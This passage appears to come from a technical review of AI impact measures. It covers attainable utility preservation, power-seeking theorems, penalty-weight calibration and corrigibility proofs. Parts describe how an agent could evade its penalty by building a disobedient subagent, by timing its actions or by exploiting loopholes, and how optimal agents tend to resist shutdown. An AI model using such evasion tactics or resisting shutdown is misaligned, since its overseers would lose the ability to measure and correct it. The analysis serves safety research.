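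This is why Turner's third design no longer measures opportunity cost. Opportunity cost is what other goals lose, and the formula contains no other goals. Suppose the factory robot takes a short cut to the crate store and wrecks the widget machine on the way. It is penalised for arriving sooner, but the penalty would be the same if the short cut had been empty, because the formula leaves out the 7.29 that the widget goal loses.

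The denominator causes another difficulty. When rewards depend only on the state, the cost of waiting is *γ* times the best action's advantage over waiting. The penalty for the best action is therefore always λ/*γ*, whether that action is stepping down a corridor or seizing a power station. Because the size of the gain cancels out, the penalty measures how close the agent comes to acting optimally. Turner saw this as useful, because the penalty would not vanish when the absolute gain was small, but it also means that the agent is penalised as heavily for harmless progress as for a dangerous advance.

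Krakovna objected in the comments that she suspected the agent would either do nothing or simply optimise its reward, depending on λ. She wanted a test in which it had to put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. Turner had tried the formula in a single small world with an off-switch, where the agent resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the earlier AUP agent. This result is somewhat encouraging, but it doesn't address her concern about whether the agent would do useful work.

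Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the idea was coherent. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel that caused fewer defects. Each makes the factory better at producing paperclips, and it is unclear from the instruction which of them Turner would forbid. Turner thought these were good questions but still felt the idea had some merit.

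### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner uses the catastrophic convergence conjecture to explain why a penalty that ignores everyone else's goals could still protect them. The conjecture is that if a goal is unaligned, the best policy for achieving it will usually cause a catastrophe, because the agent has an incentive to seek power. A catastrophe here is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike is an objective catastrophe, because it does this to nearly everybody. A goal is unaligned if some policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent becomes more far-sighted, does something people don't want.

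Two claims support the conjecture. The first is that people who keep control over the future can still make it good, even after many things have gone wrong. Human values may be complicated, but most people's prospects do not depend on small details such as whether a particular shoe was ever tied. The second is that an agent realistically has a reason to take control from people only if that helps it to achieve its own goal. Turner excludes "evil" goals, which reward harm for its own sake. The conjecture also concerns a single capable agent in the real world or something comparably complex, so a program that plays noughts and crosses is not a counterexample.

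If harm comes from seeking power, an agent with no incentive to gain power should have no incentive to cause a catastrophe. As a commenter noticed, this inference needs a slightly different claim from Turner's conjecture that unaligned goals tend to be catastrophic. The penalty depends on the claim that when an optimal policy is catastrophic, it is catastrophic because it seeks power.

Krakovna gave a counterexample to that second claim. An AI tasked with designing new viruses in a biology laboratory carelessly lets one escape. The resulting pandemic kills most people but doesn't help the AI design viruses. The own-goal penalty would penalise the AI for reading a biology textbook, which makes it better at its task, but not for causing the pandemic. She pointed out that the other global disasters people worry about, such as accidental nuclear war, don't require anyone to take over the world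 either.

Turner had already acknowledged that an AI could cause a catastrophe by mismanaging a power grid. He argued that such accidents aren't what makes a policy optimal, and that a smart agent would avoid damage that got it into trouble while people still had power over it. He agreed that the own-goal penalty would do badly at preventing ordinary side effects in SafeLife. In 2020 he put the probability of the conjecture at 70%, and the probability that an own-goal penalty is better than one on other goals for superhuman agents at 65%. An accident like the escaped virus can happen without any incentive to cause it, so preventing it would require a separate safeguard.

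### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

The formal support for the conjecture comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. It defines the power of a state as

POWER(s) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average, over a distribution of goals R, of V_R(s) − R(s).

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front puts the result on a common scale. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. An agent that can move at once between two states, and stay in either, has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

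The main argument is about swapping rewards. Suppose a very far-sighted agent at a fork can go left to a single room or right to a pair of rooms, and will settle in one of them permanently. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. The best reward is on the left in two of these and on the right in four, so going right is optimal twice as often. In general, swapping the left room's reward with that of a particular room on the right turns any goal that favours the left into one that favours the right. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so goals that favour the left can never be the majority.

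Shutdown resembles the single room, because an agent that has shut down stays in one state. If the agent could instead settle in any of a thousand other states, shutdown would be best in only one in 1,001 of the ways to assign them all different rewards. The paper proves that agents which maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown in such worlds. Its example is Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final screen and staying alive leads to thousands of other outcomes.

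Keeping options open counts as seeking power in this sense. The same theorems suggest that an optimal agent will tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves it with fewer things to do. A penalty on losses therefore reinforces the agent's existing tendency to keep its options, which helps protect the vase but does nothing to make the agent accept shutdown.

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. They also require the smaller set of options to closely match part of the larger one, which irregular randomness can prevent. "Most goals" means most rearrangements of the rewards, each counted equally, but designers don't choose rewards by rearranging them at random. The paper also does not establish when an agent that seeks power will take it from others, and the conjecture depends on that step. Even a proof that every optimal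 agent seeks power would not show that an agent that gains no power is harmless.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of power-seeking theorems in arguments about existential risk. Those arguments require that agents would disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they would prefer the branch with more rooms.

Turner extended the results in his dissertation from optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions. The original argument for focusing on optimal policies was that common training algorithms provably approach the optimal policy in the long run, so designers should know what it looks like. Turner later regretted that focus and said he had made a serious error by not listening to an early critic of it. He still thinks the theorems are informative about an agent that plans with goals of its own, but not about the policy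 that would be optimal for its training reward.

The reservation applies to the own-goal penalty as well as the theorems. The formula limits the agent's ability to collect R, which is the wrong ability to limit if training has produced a system that pursues something other than R.

### When another system does the work

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, objected that attainable utility measures what the agent itself could do, so if the agent builds a second system, a subagent, some of the agent's influence may no longer appear in the measurement. This objection applies even if the conjecture is true.

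Suppose the crate robot builds a much stronger robot and programs it to collect crates. An obedient helper would make the first robot better at almost everything, and AUP would penalise the increase. So the first robot designs its helper to disobey it. If the first robot tries to make widgets, the helper holds it back just enough that it can do no better than it could have without a helper. The attainable utility of the widget goal and the penalty both stay the same, however powerful the helper becomes.

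Armstrong's general argument is that the agent and its subagent together can always achieve at least as much for any goal as the agent can when the subagent responds in a fixed way. If the agent alone has lost nothing, the pair has lost nothing, so a limit on losses still holds for both. But a limit on the agent's gains does little to limit the pair's gains, which a designer who wants to restrain power needs to limit.

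The effect of building a subagent also depends on the baseline. When the comparison is with never having acted, Armstrong concludes that a subagent doesn't undermine relative reachability but mostly does undermine the attainable utility penalty. With the stepwise baseline, both measures fail, because once the subagent is running, the original agent can do nothing forever without penalty.

### Possible repairs

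The 2018 post had already proposed a test called intent verification, which gives the agent a prohibitive penalty for any action that doesn't improve its prospects for its own goal compared with doing nothing. This should rule out steps whose only purpose is to reduce the penalty, such as building a device to restrain itself. But Turner noted that the test works only if actions are small. If a single action covers a whole project, the useful and evasive parts can pass together. Building a helper that collects crates could also pass, because the helper improves the robot's prospects for crates.

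The own-goal penalty was partly a response to the same problem. An agent that holds down its measured ability to collect R would seem to be defeating its own purpose. Armstrong replied that the agent could avoid the penalty through timing. Suppose the subagent takes ten turns to build. If the agent finishes on schedule, the subagent restrains it for one turn and then starts to maximise R. If the agent pauses and finishes a turn late, the subagent starts maximising R at once. R is pursued from the same turn in both cases, so building and pausing leave the agent with the same attainable utility at every stage, and the penalty stays at zero. Afterwards the subagent collects R while the original agent does nothing.

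Armstrong attributed the problem to the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, which lets it change the quantity the penalty measures. Turner broadly agreed. He expected a better design to solve the problem, as earlier revisions had solved others, but the own-goal formula does not solve it.

Penalising only losses, relative to a baseline in which the agent never acted, survives the objection, but it lets the agent gain power without penalty, with or without a subagent. A designer can also track features of the world instead of what the agent could do, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to monitor billions of variables. With the same baseline, a change then counts whichever system causes it. But the designer must again choose the variables, which attainable utility was meant to avoid.

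## Setting the weight between the task and the penalty

The penalty weight λ sets how much task reward an agent will give up to avoid one unit of penalty. At λ = 5, it will give up at most 5 units of reward. Every plan therefore has a break-even weight, which is its discounted task reward divided by its discounted penalty. The agent prefers the plan to doing nothing only when λ is below that weight.

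In the three-state world, the penalty for going to purple is 0.855 if the agent can leave and 4.5 if it can't. The move breaks even at a λ of about 10.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so any λ in between blocks only the irreversible move. The range is wider for a more far-sighted agent, because the lower end stays at 2 whatever the discount factor, while the upper end is 2/(1 − *γ*²), which is 2.7 at a *γ* of 0.5 and about 250 at 0.996.

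### When no weight works

That range exists because purple gives the same reward whether or not the door locks. Suppose instead that the reversible plan has a reward of 9 and the irreversible plan has a reward of 54, with the same penalties as before. The irreversible plan's reward now equals its weighted penalty at a λ of 12. Whenever λ is low enough for the reversible plan to be better than doing nothing, the irreversible plan is better still, and above 12 the agent does nothing. No λ makes the agent choose the reversible plan, because the irreversible plan has 6 times the reward but only 5.3 times the penalty.

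Designers need to take this case seriously. They add the penalty because the task reward may be wrong, and one possible error is a reward that is far too high for a harmful outcome.

A single λ also has to cover all of the agent's decisions. Suppose the factory robot earns 0.1 for tidying a shelf, with a penalty of 0.05, and 100 for a shortcut that wrecks a machine, with a penalty of 20. The break-even weights are 2 and 5, so any λ low enough to let the robot tidy the shelf also lets it wreck the machine.

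### Why the units matter

Multiplying the task reward by 10 doesn't change the behavior of an agent without a penalty, but for an AUP agent in the three-state world it raises the break-even weights from 10.5 and 2 to 105 and 20. An AUP agent with λ = 5 therefore now walks into the locked room.

The same λ also has a different effect in the two AUP formulas. The division in the 2019 version raises the two break-even weights to about 85 and 16, so a λ of 5, which blocks the locked room under the 2020 formula, permits it under the 2019 one.

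The division does make λ easier to interpret in some worlds. In most of the 2019 test worlds, Turner and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which also ended the episode. The agent could earn no auxiliary reward after that, so the penalty for finishing was 1 and the net reward was 1 − λ, whichever auxiliary goals the designers had drawn at random. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. At the default λ of 0.67, it kept a third of the reward. But this limit on λ depends on the task reward, so it would be 10 if the goal square were worth 10.

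### What would make one weight correct

Turner and colleagues say, loosely, that λ can express how wrong the designers believe the task reward to be. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) makes this more precise by modeling an agent that starts out unsure of its true objective and learns it at a later time step. The paper shows that the best policy until then trades off the reward the agent expects from its provisional objective against its ability to achieve a range of future tasks. The weight between the two is no longer a matter of taste, because it follows from what the agent believes and when it expects to be corrected.

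Turner also considers a true goal that arrives with a fixed probability *p* on each step. Writing out the expected total shows that the agent should treat each later state as if it paid

average reward + (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × average attainable utility,

where both averages run over the goals that might turn out to be right. (The agent also discounts later states more heavily, since the correction may have come by then.) If *p* is 0.1, a unit of average attainable utility is worth 0.11 units of reward. If *p* is 0.5, it is worth a full unit.

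For example, suppose the right goal is purple with probability 80% and green otherwise, and purple locks. An agent that enters purple at once can expect 7.2. Waiting at the centre for the answer is better only if *p* is above about 0.44. If the agent is 95% sure of purple, it should enter at once, no matter how soon the answer would come, because waiting uses up a step.

This is the best available account of what the weight should mean, but it doesn't quite justify AUP. It treats a rise in average attainable utility as a benefit, so it gives a reason to penalise losses but not gains, whereas AUP penalises both. The designers also need to estimate *p*, and it is hard to see how they could do that for a mistake they haven't noticed.

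### A budget instead of a price

Designers could also have the agent choose the most rewarding plan whose total penalty stays within a fixed limit. Turner compared this rule with the weighted sum, using the example of a person choosing between jobs. Mowing a lawn takes one hour and pays $20, and a newspaper route takes four hours and pays $45. Hours stand for impact and dollars for task reward, so λ is the value the person puts on an hour.

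The newspaper route pays $11.25 an hour on average, but someone who could mow the lawn instead should take the route only if they value an hour at less than $8.33, because its three extra hours bring in only $25 more. Turner proves the general rule that, as the penalty weight λ falls, the agent switches to a plan with more impact when λ drops below the extra reward divided by the extra penalty. Each further switch adds less reward per unit of added penalty than the last.

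If another job takes three hours and pays $30, a person with a budget of three hours would choose it, but it is not the best choice under the weighted sum for any value of λ. It is better than mowing only when an hour is worth less than $5, and the newspaper route is then better than both. Turner proves that any plan that can be chosen under the weighted sum can also be chosen under some budget, but some plans chosen under a budget are not chosen under any weight. A budget of 1 would likewise make the agent choose the reversible plan in the earlier example, even though the irreversible one earns six times as much.

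When the penalty is limited by a budget, rescaling the task reward doesn't change which plan the agent chooses, because only the order of the plans matters. Rescaling the penalty changes how much impact the budget allows, so the designers still need to know how much impact one unit of penalty represents.

The drawback is that the agent isn't penalized for impact until it reaches the limit. A person with four hours available would take the newspaper route even if it paid $21, spending three extra hours to earn one more dollar. Turner mostly works with the weighted sum because it accounts for these diminishing returns and tends to let designers relax the penalty further before the agent selects a catastrophic plan. His result guarantees that the agent will select a reasonable plan before a catastrophic one only if the weighted sum can select that reasonable plan at some penalty weight.

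One commenter preferred a budget because an AI might find a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and would choose it under a weighted sum. Turner replied that he was assuming utility between 0 and 1, which limits how large a penalty any plan's utility can outweigh.

### Starting strict and relaxing slowly

Turner advises starting with a λ so high that the agent does almost nothing, then lowering it gradually until the agent does something useful. A single reduction could skip the useful plans and lead the agent to choose a catastrophic one. He shows that four numbers are enough to rule this out: the largest penalty of any reasonable plan, the smallest penalty of any catastrophic one, and the lowest and highest utility in the range the designers would find satisfactory.

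Suppose reasonable plans have a penalty of at most 1 and catastrophic plans at least 10, and that satisfactory utility runs from 0.4 to 0.7. Once λ has fallen to 0.3, the best reasonable plan scores at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 after the penalty, which is more than any unsatisfactory plan can score. A catastrophic plan has a utility of at most 1, so it can't beat doing nothing until λ is below 0.1. The range of λ that produces a satisfactory plan without allowing a catastrophic one therefore spans at least a factor of 3.

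The catastrophic plan has to beat a reasonable plan as well as inaction. Compared with the reasonable plan, it adds at most 0.6 in utility and at least 9 units of penalty, so the agent would choose it only if λ were below 0.067. This widens the margin to a factor of 4.5. Designers who halve λ at each stage can't skip over a margin of 3, but designers who divide it by 10 could.

The margin is relative, so it doesn't give a safe starting point. Turner suggests starting at one unit, defined as the impact of making one paperclip.

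All of this assumes that catastrophes score ten times as high as reasonable plans. Turner accepts that designers will reason about that ratio informally. The theorem is useful because it identifies the ratio as the number they have to argue about, but it can't supply its value. If the penalty misses some kinds of damage, it may give a catastrophe a very low score, and then lowering λ slowly doesn't help.

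### Adjusting the weight after each mistake

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the designers' choice of λ with a rule that adjusts it while the agent is working. The method also doesn't need to learn how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal. It can use any set of numerical scores instead, including ratings from smaller language models that act as overseers.

At each step the agent has a list of possible actions, one of which is a cautious baseline. It gives each action a utility score *U*, and each overseer *i* gives it a score *qᵢ*. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the overseers' scores for the action and for the baseline, ignoring signs. The agent chooses the action with the highest *U* − λ × penalty. It then observes a loss between 0 and 1, which measures the harm done, and updates the weight:

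λ(*t* + 1) = λ(*t*) + *η*(loss − target).

The target is the average loss the designers will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustments. With *η* at 0.1 and a target of 10%, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore cancel out one harmful step, so λ holds steady when one step in ten is harmful. The penalty doesn't need to be rescaled, because λ adjusts to the units of the scores.

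The paper proves that after *T* steps the average loss is at most

target + ((λ* − λ₀)/*η* + 1)/*T*,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is the weight at which the agent always picks the baseline. This λ* is the largest ratio of utility gained to penalty incurred for any action in any state, so it is the highest break-even weight. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets.

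The proof depends on the baseline being safe. Once λ reaches λ*, the agent takes the baseline action, the loss is zero and λ can't rise further. Each excess loss raises λ by η times its size, so a limit on λ also limits the total excess. If the baseline does harm, as doing nothing would for a car on a winding road, λ can rise forever while the losses continue. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions, and a penalty above zero for every action other than the baseline.

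The guarantee takes time to become useful. If λ* is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, then with a target of 5% the guaranteed bound is 16% after 100 steps and about 6% after 1,000. An example in the paper shows why the bound can't be much tighter. An agent has one harmful action that it prefers to the baseline, and it repeats that action until λ has risen far enough to stop it. With these numbers, it would do harm eleven times in a row. Starting λ at λ* would avoid this, in line with Turner's advice to start strict, but the designers would have to know λ*.

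Random errors in the observed loss and limited delays in observing it each add a term that shrinks over time, but the effect of a consistent bias doesn't shrink. If the judge always reports the loss as 0.05 lower than it is, the true average can stay 0.05 above the target.

The paper tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each action on criteria such as harm and honesty. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. These are the results for *Hero of Kendrickstone*, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

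| Setting | Violations | Highest λ | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The violation rates came out close to the targets. At 15% the agent lost no reward compared with having no penalty, while at 5% it lost about a quarter. Rewards varied by 7 to 13 points between runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

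The zero in the first row is true by definition, because the loss counted only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond the least harmful action available, and the baseline was that action. This setup guaranteed the theorem's main condition, so the test doesn't show how hard it would be to find a safe baseline elsewhere. Another call to Sonnet identified the violations, so the method had a judge of harm available at every step, which AUP's random goals were meant to make unnecessary.

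The update rule also lets harm rise back toward the target after falling below it. During a long run of harmless steps, λ keeps falling until the agent does harm again or has no harmful action it prefers. This is tolerable when the harm is rudeness in a text game. The paper acknowledges that a long-run rate is a poor fit for very rare catastrophes. It is also a poor fit for the smashed machine in the factory, where the first loss is the one that matters.

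### Putting the penalty first

A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty, so if the reward has no upper limit, no finite penalty can guarantee that the agent will comply. With λ at 5, the agent in the three-state world stays out of the locked room when entering earns a reward of 1 per step, but enters when the reward is above 2.5. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, argues on these grounds against penalizing rule violations by deducting from the reward.

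Alcaraz's agent instead learns the expected reward and the expected number of violations separately. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward, which is called a lexicographic order. In his example, a self-driving taxi can stop illegally in the road for a passenger (for a reward of 100), exceed the speed limit (80), or drive legally at 50 km/h (60) or 30 km/h (40). The agent drives at 50 km/h. An agent with a penalty of λ for each violation would do the same if λ were above 40, but if the illegal stop were worth 1,000, λ would have to be above 940.

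*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies the idea to a form of AUP. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi ranks five objectives: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The impact term measures how far the agent expects a set of auxiliary scores to move from their present levels, given its uncertainty about the state of the world. Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the best policy always waits for approval, never lies and incurs no impact penalty, and only then pursues the task.

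The formula is a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights, although Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic. If task utility lies between −*B* and *B* and the smallest penalty above zero is *c*, the impact weight must be more than 2*B*/*c* times the task weight. This is because avoiding the penalty lowers task utility by at most 2*B* and reduces the penalty by at least *c*. For example, if *B* is 1 and *c* is 0.01, the impact weight must be more than 200 times the task weight. This answers Alcaraz's objection in a different way, since a finite λ is enough when the reward is bounded.

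The proof gets harder when the agent acts repeatedly, because rewards on later steps can outweigh a violation now. According to Nayebi, larger weights can solve this only for very short-sighted agents, with *γ* below 1/3 at best. The AUP experiments mostly used a *γ* of 0.996. For higher values, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards. Clipping only the task reward wouldn't be enough. At a *γ* of 0.5 or more, the required inequality fails even with a task reward of zero, because the safety terms, which have the largest weights, also contribute to later rewards. Nayebi leaves setting the gaps between the weights automatically to future work.

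### The cost of strict priority

AUP with enough auxiliary goals penalises every action whose effects differ from those of doing nothing, so an agent that put avoiding this penalty strictly ahead of its task would never do anything. In the three-state world, it wouldn't enter purple even with the door open. Nayebi's proof avoids the problem by comparing every policy with one that incurs no impact penalty, which assumes that such a policy exists. In the version with repeated actions, any penalty above zero counts as a failure.

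Alcaraz concedes that strict priority can be too strict even for ordinary rules. In one example, the first action earns a reward of 10 with no expected violations, and the second earns 15 with 0.2 expected violations. The strict agent takes the first action. It would still do so if the second earned a million, or if the second's expected violations were 0.001 instead of 0.2 and were only an error in a value the agent hadn't finished learning.

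To fix this, he gives the agent a tolerance, *δ*. The agent considers every action whose expected violations are within *δ* of the lowest and picks the one with the highest reward. With *δ* at 0.3, it takes the 15. In a simulated taxi world, the strict agent drove the long way round, while an agent with a tolerance of one violation cut across the pavement and earned more reward.

A tolerance *δ* on the impact penalty gives the agent an allowance for each decision. With *δ* between 0.855 and 4.5, the agent could enter purple only if it could leave, whatever the reward. But the agent gets a new allowance at every step, so a long series of tolerable actions could add up to a change that the designers would never have allowed at once. Choosing *δ* is also no easier than choosing λ.

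Strict priority also makes loopholes more attractive. In another of Alcaraz's taxi worlds, where the agent lost nothing by waiting, it delayed its trip until evening because an exception then allowed it to drive fast without committing a violation. An agent with a finite λ will give up only a limited amount of reward to reduce its measured penalty, but a strict agent will give up any amount. If building a disobedient helper or waiting a step before disabling the off-switch lowers the measured penalty even slightly, the strict agent prefers it to doing the task openly. Alcaraz addresses the taxi problem by adding another rank above the reward, which counts the times the agent ignores a rule after bringing about the exception itself. This works when the exceptions are written into a rulebook, but there is no such list of the gaps in an impact measure.

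## Which goals, and whose, the penalty should preserve

An AUP agent is penalized only for changes in the attainable utility of its auxiliary goals, whatever weight the designers give the penalty. Designers usually draw these goals at random, so the goals contain no information about what people want. In his dissertation, Turner hopes that an agent that keeps its ability to achieve random goals will also keep its ability to achieve the correct one.

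### A bet on shared conditions

Preserving the auxiliary goals may also preserve the correct goal, because many goals depend on the same conditions. In Turner's example, a robot that spills paint in a factory interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. Suppose that 24 of the robot's 30 auxiliary goals require one, each with an attainable utility of 7.29, and that the spill reduces all 24 to zero. The average change across the 30 goals is 5.83, which gives the robot a strong reason to avoid the spill. If the correct goal resembles the auxiliary goals, there is an 80% chance that it also requires a clean floor, in which case the penalty protects it even though it isn't one of the 30.

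No list of auxiliary goals can protect every conceivable goal, because a spill that hinders the goal of a clean floor advances the opposite goal. The no-free-lunch theorem rests on such pairs. The penalty assumes, without a guarantee, that the correct goal depends on conditions that many auxiliary goals share.

Turner has also suggested that for very capable agents it hardly matters which goals are on the list, because power helps with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect the penalty to apply to large gains in power, but not to expect it to protect ordinary objects such as a vase.

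### What random goals miss

An average can hide a large loss to one goal. Suppose again that the robot has 30 auxiliary goals worth 7.29 each. A shortcut that wrecks the widget machine reduces the widget goal to zero and leaves the other 29 alone, so the average change is 0.24. A harmless detour that delays all 30 goals by one step lowers each by 0.73, so the average change is 0.73, three times the shortcut's penalty. Any λ high enough to make the robot give up a certain amount of reward to save the machine would also make it give up three times that amount to avoid the detour.

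Random goals can also fail to reflect what people value. Suppose a robot can move between any two of 1,000 places in one step, and can permanently break a vase. A random goal assigns a separate reward between 0 and 1 to every combination of a place and a condition of the vase. For half of these goals, the best combination has a broken vase, so breaking it causes no lasting loss. For the others, one of the 1,000 remaining combinations is usually almost as good. With *γ* at 0.996, the lasting loss in a random goal's attainable utility averages 0.12, while an ordinary step between two places changes that utility by about 0.33. The vase's owner, whose goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the vase is intact, loses almost 250.

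With ten places instead of 1,000, the average lasting loss would be about 11, and the penalty for breaking the vase would be easy to distinguish from the penalty for taking a step. Random goals over states may therefore work better in small test worlds than in large ones.

Krakovna has raised a version of this problem for the real world, where random goals might mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner answered that his proposal for advanced agents scores what the agent observes instead of physical states, and that a list of goals containing only survival would not have the problem. Krakovna agreed about survival. She considered limiting what the agent can perceive, so that all arrangements of air look the same to it, but such an agent might also fail to notice a poisonous gas. She also suggested choosing goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about and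 relying on generalisation for the rest. That requires some knowledge of human values, though probably much less than a complete account.

Goals about people aren't automatically safer. A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* imagined a list of goals defined over human behaviour. An agent could kill everyone and replace them with robots that behaved just as the people would have, and this would make no difference to any goal on the list.

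### Objective, safe and useful

In another comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Rohin Shah argued that an impact measure will struggle to be both objective (independent of human values) and safe (ruling out every catastrophic plan) while still letting the agent do something useful.

Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to achieve. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a penalty of 1.01 on everything except inaction is objective and safe, but the agent never acts. An agent with no penalty is objective and useful, but not safe. An agent that knows exactly what people want can be safe and useful, but its designers must already have solved the problem the impact measure was supposed to avoid.

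Shah's main concern was that an AUP agent might be unable to do anything useful. Most actions could make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, and AUP penalises changes in the chance of shutdown. If shutdown would reduce attainable utility by 200 units for the average auxiliary goal, an action that raises the probability of shutdown by one percentage point has a penalty of 2 before weighting. That is more than the penalty for any move the agent can undo in one step.

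Shah used the board game Go to illustrate the tension between objectivity and safety. If people had cared above all about human superiority at games, the program AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. An objective measure has to score AlphaGo's victory the same way whatever people value. If it forbids the victory, it probably forbids most useful work too. If it allows the victory, it does so even when people's values would make that victory a catastrophe.

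Turner replied that people who lose to a machine can still switch it off and go on winning, so they keep the ability to be the best. One defeat would be catastrophic only for a goal that a single event can ruin forever, and he didn't think people have such goals. He thought real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, while people can recover from lesser harms.

Another researcher proposed "never cause an instance of extreme suffering" as a goal of this kind. Turner answered that people want as little suffering as possible. If their goal were all-or-nothing, learning of one terrible event in the distant past would permanently ruin part of the universe's value for them. He accepted that preventing temporary harms would be a bonus and not the main purpose of his measure. This narrower purpose makes the safety requirement easier to meet, but it leaves out much of what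 "side effect" normally covers, including temporary suffering.

Shah and Turner also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Turner pointed out that nobody had described a catastrophe with low objective impact, or a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue in some low-impact way. Shah replied that if a formula doesn't capture the underlying concept, he expected a counterexample to exist even if nobody had found one. He wanted an argument that covered all possible cases. In Armstrong's example of the disobedient helper, an agent gains power while its measured penalty stays at zero, which suggests that Shah was right to ask for such an argument.

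In 2019 Turner asked other researchers why they were pessimistic about impact measures. One answered that what counts as a negative side effect is probably too complex to capture, and that AUP therefore aims only to prevent catastrophes. But an agent that only avoids catastrophes could still do serious harm while designing a better product, so people would have to reserve it for work important enough to justify that risk.

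Another objection was that the most likely disasters may not involve any single high-impact action. People will want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage a world that is changing ever faster. They could gradually lose control of events while every system does roughly what its designers intended, and it is unclear why the harmful changes would score higher than the useful ones. Turner replied that a limit on each agent would slow the changes down and prevent sudden gains in capability, provided that the agents' combined effects didn't exceed the sum of their limits. He also thought that low-impact systems that only answer questions could help researchers solve the rest of the problem. These replies depend on everyone using the limit, and Turner listed competitive pressure to drop it among his reasons for pessimism.

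### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

If random goals contain too little information about what people want, designers can say more about which goals are likely to matter. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the observation that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that breaks the vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore gets an additional reward in each state *s*:

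future-task reward(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s).

Each future task *i* consists of reaching one particular state. Its value Vᵢ(s) is *γ* to the power of the number of steps needed to reach that state from s, or zero if the agent can't reach it. F(i) is the probability that task *i* comes next. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − *γ* before that, because the method treats 1 − *γ* as the chance that the task ends on any given step. The designers set β as high as they can while still letting the agent complete its current task.

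F can include information about human values, but Krakovna and colleagues simply made every state equally likely to be the next goal, and suggested learning the probabilities from human feedback in later work. They expected simple tasks to cover complicated ones, since an agent that leaves two vases intact can also do a job that needs both. That argument shows that the damage counts, but with equal probabilities its weight can still shrink in a large world, as in the vase example above. If F instead gives all the probability to returning to the starting state, the formula rewards only reversibility.

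A reward for future tasks brings back the interference problem from the sushi restaurant, because no later task can involve a dish that a customer has eaten. The paper shows with a two-state world how hard it is to prevent this by adjusting F. In the sushi example, the two states would be a dish that is still on the belt and a dish that somebody has eaten, and the change from the first to the second is irreversible. The agent interferes whenever

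F(sushi on the belt) > (1 − *γ*) × F(sushi eaten).

With *γ* at 0.99, the agent leaves the customer alone only if tasks that need an eaten dish are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need an uneaten one, because the agent can still let the dish be eaten if a later task requires it but can never undo the eating.

The paper's solution is to compare the real agent with an imagined one that did nothing during the current task and then starts on the same future task. The real agent gets the reward for that future task only once both have reached the goal. If the real agent could get there in 5 steps and the imagined agent would need 10, the task is worth *γ*¹⁰. If the imagined agent could never get there, the task is worth nothing, so saving the sushi earns nothing. In the sushi test, agents that learned exact values took the dish in every episode without this comparison and in none with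 it.

In deterministic worlds, the future-task approach creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Its contribution is therefore mostly an explanation of the penalty's purpose and a place to add information about values. The paper also describes a method that infers preferences from how people have already arranged the environment. For this method, designers must list the relevant features, which adds to the work that the impact measure was meant to reduce.

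### Acting before the goal is known

Turner and colleagues specify more exactly which goals deserve weight. They model an agent that learns its true goal late as a player in a game with a person, which they call a delayed specification game. Until the person announces the goal, the agent has only a probability for each possible goal.

Turner and colleagues compare the agent to a taxi driver without a passenger, who does better to wait near many likely passengers than to stay equally close to every possible address. The comparison suggests that the agent should preserve its ability to pursue the goals it is likely to be given, rather than all possible goals equally.

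When the announcement comes with probability *p* on every step, average attainable utility has a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*) relative to average reward, as in the previous section. The weight is the odds that the agent learns the goal on a given step. (If the designers know only that they will correct the agent after ten steps on average, Turner and colleagues recommend assuming a constant *p* of 0.1, because it adds the least information to what they know.)

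To get something like an impact penalty, Turner and colleagues subtract, with the same weight, the average attainable utility that the agent would have now if it had done nothing from the start. The result is

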